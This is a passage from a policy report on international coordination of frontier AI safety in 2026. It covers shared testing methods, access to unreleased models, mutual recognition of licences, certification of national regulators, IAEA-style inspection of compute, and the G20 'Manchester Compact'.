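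In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by members. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish their methods but withhold dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. A licensing authority could do this easily, but a voluntary tester often can't.

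### Sharing unreleased models

Any institute can download an open-weight model, but a foreign institute needs an American company's consent, and perhaps the US government's, to test a model the company has not yet released. Captain Compliance's *Governments Want Access Before AI Launches*, citing Politico, described European officials as increasingly frustrated that other governments had received early access to Mythos.

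It is unclear whether American rules allow this kind of sharing. The White House has withdrawn its September request about British testers, but it still has not published its framework for reviewing models. In mid-October, Conner listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework limits who can use a model during the 30-day review, and that limit may or may not exclude British testers.

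Export law is a separate obstacle to testing by foreign institutes. A foreign institute can test a model without receiving its weights, by sending prompts to the developer's computers. But the June order against Anthropic covered foreign nationals' access to a model wherever it was running. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company a 90-minute deadline. A similar order could end a foreign institute's two-week test within hours.

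Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) argues that the embargo undermined the administration's plan to spread American AI around the world and made other countries want "AI sovereignty", meaning AI they control themselves, even more. The embargo also gave those countries a reason not to let their safety decisions depend on American cooperation.

### Mutual recognition of tests or licences

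Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests or licences. Accepting a test is a much smaller commitment than accepting a licence. The United States and the European Union, for example, accept each other's routine inspections of medicine factories, but each still decides for itself which medicines to approve. Similarly, Japan could accept a British test of a model's hacking ability but refuse to license the model because it was less willing than Britain to take the risk.

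If countries recognised each other's tests, scarce experts would not have to repeat each other's work. Recognising each other's licences would also save developers from applying in every country, but each country would then depend on the others' judgement. Suppose ten countries recognise each other's licences, and each authority has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can apply to one after another, the chance that at least one approves the model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice the authorities would make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but a developer could also go straight to the most lenient one.

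The countries could prevent this by agreeing that a refusal in one applies in all of them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that groups of countries controlling exports of weapons technology have a similar "no undercut" policy. It stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter.

Countries also need a way to notice when a partner's testers are careless. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests extending to AI the existing accreditation networks, IAF and ILAC, which connect the bodies that check whether certifiers and laboratories are competent. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Electrotechnical Commission organises peer reviews among the bodies that certify electrical products, and forbids countries from repeating each other's tests. That ban keeps governments from using tests to obstruct foreign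 goods. A similar ban would be a mistake for frontier AI, because a second team may well find a jailbreak that the first one missed.

Countries that recognise each other's licences also need some legal procedures for dealing with problems across borders. The index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether countries have a way to handle cross-border complaints, have carried out joint investigations and have made decisions about foreign AI providers. Without such procedures, a country that doubted a partner's licence could do little except stop recognising it.

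Countries that recognise each other's AI licences would need the right to stop a model's use in an emergency before the country that licensed it does, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Regulators around the world had relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the aircraft. After the second crash, China grounded it on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA did. European regulators later carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

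### Certifying countries instead of companies

Instead of reviewing another country's decisions one at a time, governments could judge whether its regulator is good enough. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization to do this for civilian AI. It would work as follows:

1. A group of countries sets up the organisation and agrees on minimum standards.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to developers.
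3. The organisation audits each country, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them. It certifies those that pass.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

The national regulators could issue three kinds of licence. One would cover models above a compute threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which ControlAI would require a training licence. The second would cover companies that train large models, and the third data centres with more than, say, 1,000 specialised chips. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

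In a stronger version, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker is usually costly, so each country waits for another to do it. If the bans are already law, they apply automatically unless legislators act to stop them. Harack (2024) adds in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* that none of this requires a treaty. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the scheme could begin with a few major countries.

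The trade bans are meant to offset what a country gains by not licensing. In the earlier two-country example, a country gained one unit by not licensing when the other country licensed. If it also lost trade worth more than one unit, it would do better to license.

Trager and colleagues base the plan on three existing bodies:

- **Civil aviation:** The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground anyone, but the FAA can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short.
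- **Shipping:** The International Maritime Organization audits countries in a similar way. If a country fails to meet important standards, other countries may detain its ships or refuse to let them into port.
- **Money laundering:** The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks whether a country's rules work in practice, using 11 intended outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

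Trager and colleagues report that accidents in civil aviation fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft also became far better in those years, so ICAO can't account for all of the improvement. Compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

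AI would be harder to control than aircraft or ships. An official at an airport can see which airline has landed, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a water pump with help from an uncertified model. The bans would therefore work best against large companies that sell AI services openly, as would a single country's conditions of sale.

The countries that matter most would be the hardest to punish. In 2025 FATF's blacklist consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Most banks can avoid those countries at little cost, but a ban on American AI would cut the certified countries off from most of the best models, so they might prefer to weaken the standards. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left the stronger version of the scheme, others might follow.

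The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues think arms control would take longer and shouldn't delay civilian rules. Starting with civilian rules is sensible, but it would let a government take a dangerous project out of the scheme by moving it into its defence ministry.

### An international agency with inspectors

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declarations with visits, seals and cameras. The agency can refer violations to the United Nations Security Council.

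In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) place this kind of inspection at the most intrusive end of a range of monitoring methods. The least intrusive is self-reporting by countries, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Audits of national regulators, like ICAO's, fall in the middle. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

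The nuclear comparison has several weak points. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check the claims of countries without nuclear weapons. AI inspectors would have to begin with the leaders, the United States and China, which can both veto Security Council action. The nuclear powers also share an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas the leading AI countries mainly worry about each other.

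Inspectors might also learn secrets. Historians believe some countries used the IAEA to acquire nuclear knowledge, and an inspector at an AI site could memorize a valuable training method. Each government may also suspect the other of cheating at a site the inspectors don't know about. Ho and colleagues note that countries struggled to agree on verification for chemical weapons and failed to agree on it for biological ones.

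The case for inspection depends largely on computing power, because chips, unlike model weights, are physical objects. A leading chip of 2023 could perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days. With cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales records could all reveal a site of that size.

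A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 320 of the same chips, which fit in an ordinary server room, so a treaty with a low threshold would be much harder to verify than one with a high threshold. A developer could also split a large run among small sites, so inspectors would have to track who owned the chips as well as where the big data centres were. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry of chip owners for this reason.

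Inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out what its chips are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check that the saved weights matched. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. With several methods in place, a government would have to defeat all of them to cheat undetected. But much of the technology still needs development, and each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with it.

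Even perfect monitoring of computation would miss abilities a model gained through distillation, and no inspector can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model's weights. An agency could probably verify a limit on very large training runs long before it could verify that nobody was using a forbidden model.

### Objections to binding agreements

Critics expect international rules to arrive too late, but governments have sometimes moved quickly. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO, though they were planning for an industry they all wanted to grow. In 2023, Trager and colleagues hoped a summit could start a process to settle the structure of their proposed AI organisation within six months. Three years later, the organisation doesn't exist. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of leading or friendly countries deal with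 urgent risks first. Friendly countries would also trust each other with more information, but countries left out would have less reason to accept the rules later.

An agreement that everyone has to accept may also set standards too low. Suppose one country wants safeguards that withstand 40 hours of expert attack and another will agree to no more than five. If they settle on five as a minimum, the stricter country can still demand 40 at home, just as the FAA runs its own checks on top of ICAO's. But to make trade easier, the agreement might forbid extra requirements, which would weaken the stricter country's protection.

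Secrecy can also undermine the standards. If one company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would need to fall to 10²⁵ to cover models with the same abilities. But explaining the change would reveal to competitors that such a discovery was possible. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend the change without giving its reasons, as governments sometimes share intelligence without naming their sources. They concede that other countries may find this less persuasive.

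Governments may also object to losing control. A country that recognises foreign licences might have to admit a model its own testers distrust, and one bound by a treaty might have to forbid a model it wants. Certification preserves more control because national regulators still make each decision. Countries without leading developers worry that the leading countries will write the rules for everyone. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and a similar arrangement for AI would attract the leading countries but leave the others with less influence.

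### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, governments are still discussing principles. A photograph published by the Center for American Progress shows G7 leaders meeting partner countries and AI executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman, in Evian, France, on 17 June. The G7 is a convenient place for friendly countries to start, but China isn't a member.

Britain is aiming for the larger G20, which includes both China and the United States. In September, Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for the compact:

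- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these aims requires a licence. The third would give outside testers a role, but it doesn't specify what happens if they find a serious danger. Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. For now, the compact most closely resembles shared test methods, the least binding form of coordination. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant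 limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems. The warning is a reason to act quickly but also to avoid writing today's methods into a treaty that would be hard to change.

A British parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). One argument for this order is that Britain relies on foreign models and could achieve more with other countries' help. But a law giving UK AISI the right to examine models sold in Britain wouldn't need foreign agreement. It might also make Britain more persuasive, because other governments could see it accepting the kind of rules it recommends. If Britain waits for the G20 and the talks fail, it could end up with neither a law nor a compact.

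Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The American framework is a weak basis for coordination because it relies on cooperation with developers and exempts open models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

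The American and Chinese governments have reached narrow agreement on AI before. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation the following July. In talks in July 2026, according to Reuters, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. That is a commercial dispute, and discussing it is some way from agreeing on dangerous models. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro might be an easier place to start. Anyone can download it, so American and Chinese testers could run the same hacking tests and compare results without either side revealing an unreleased model.
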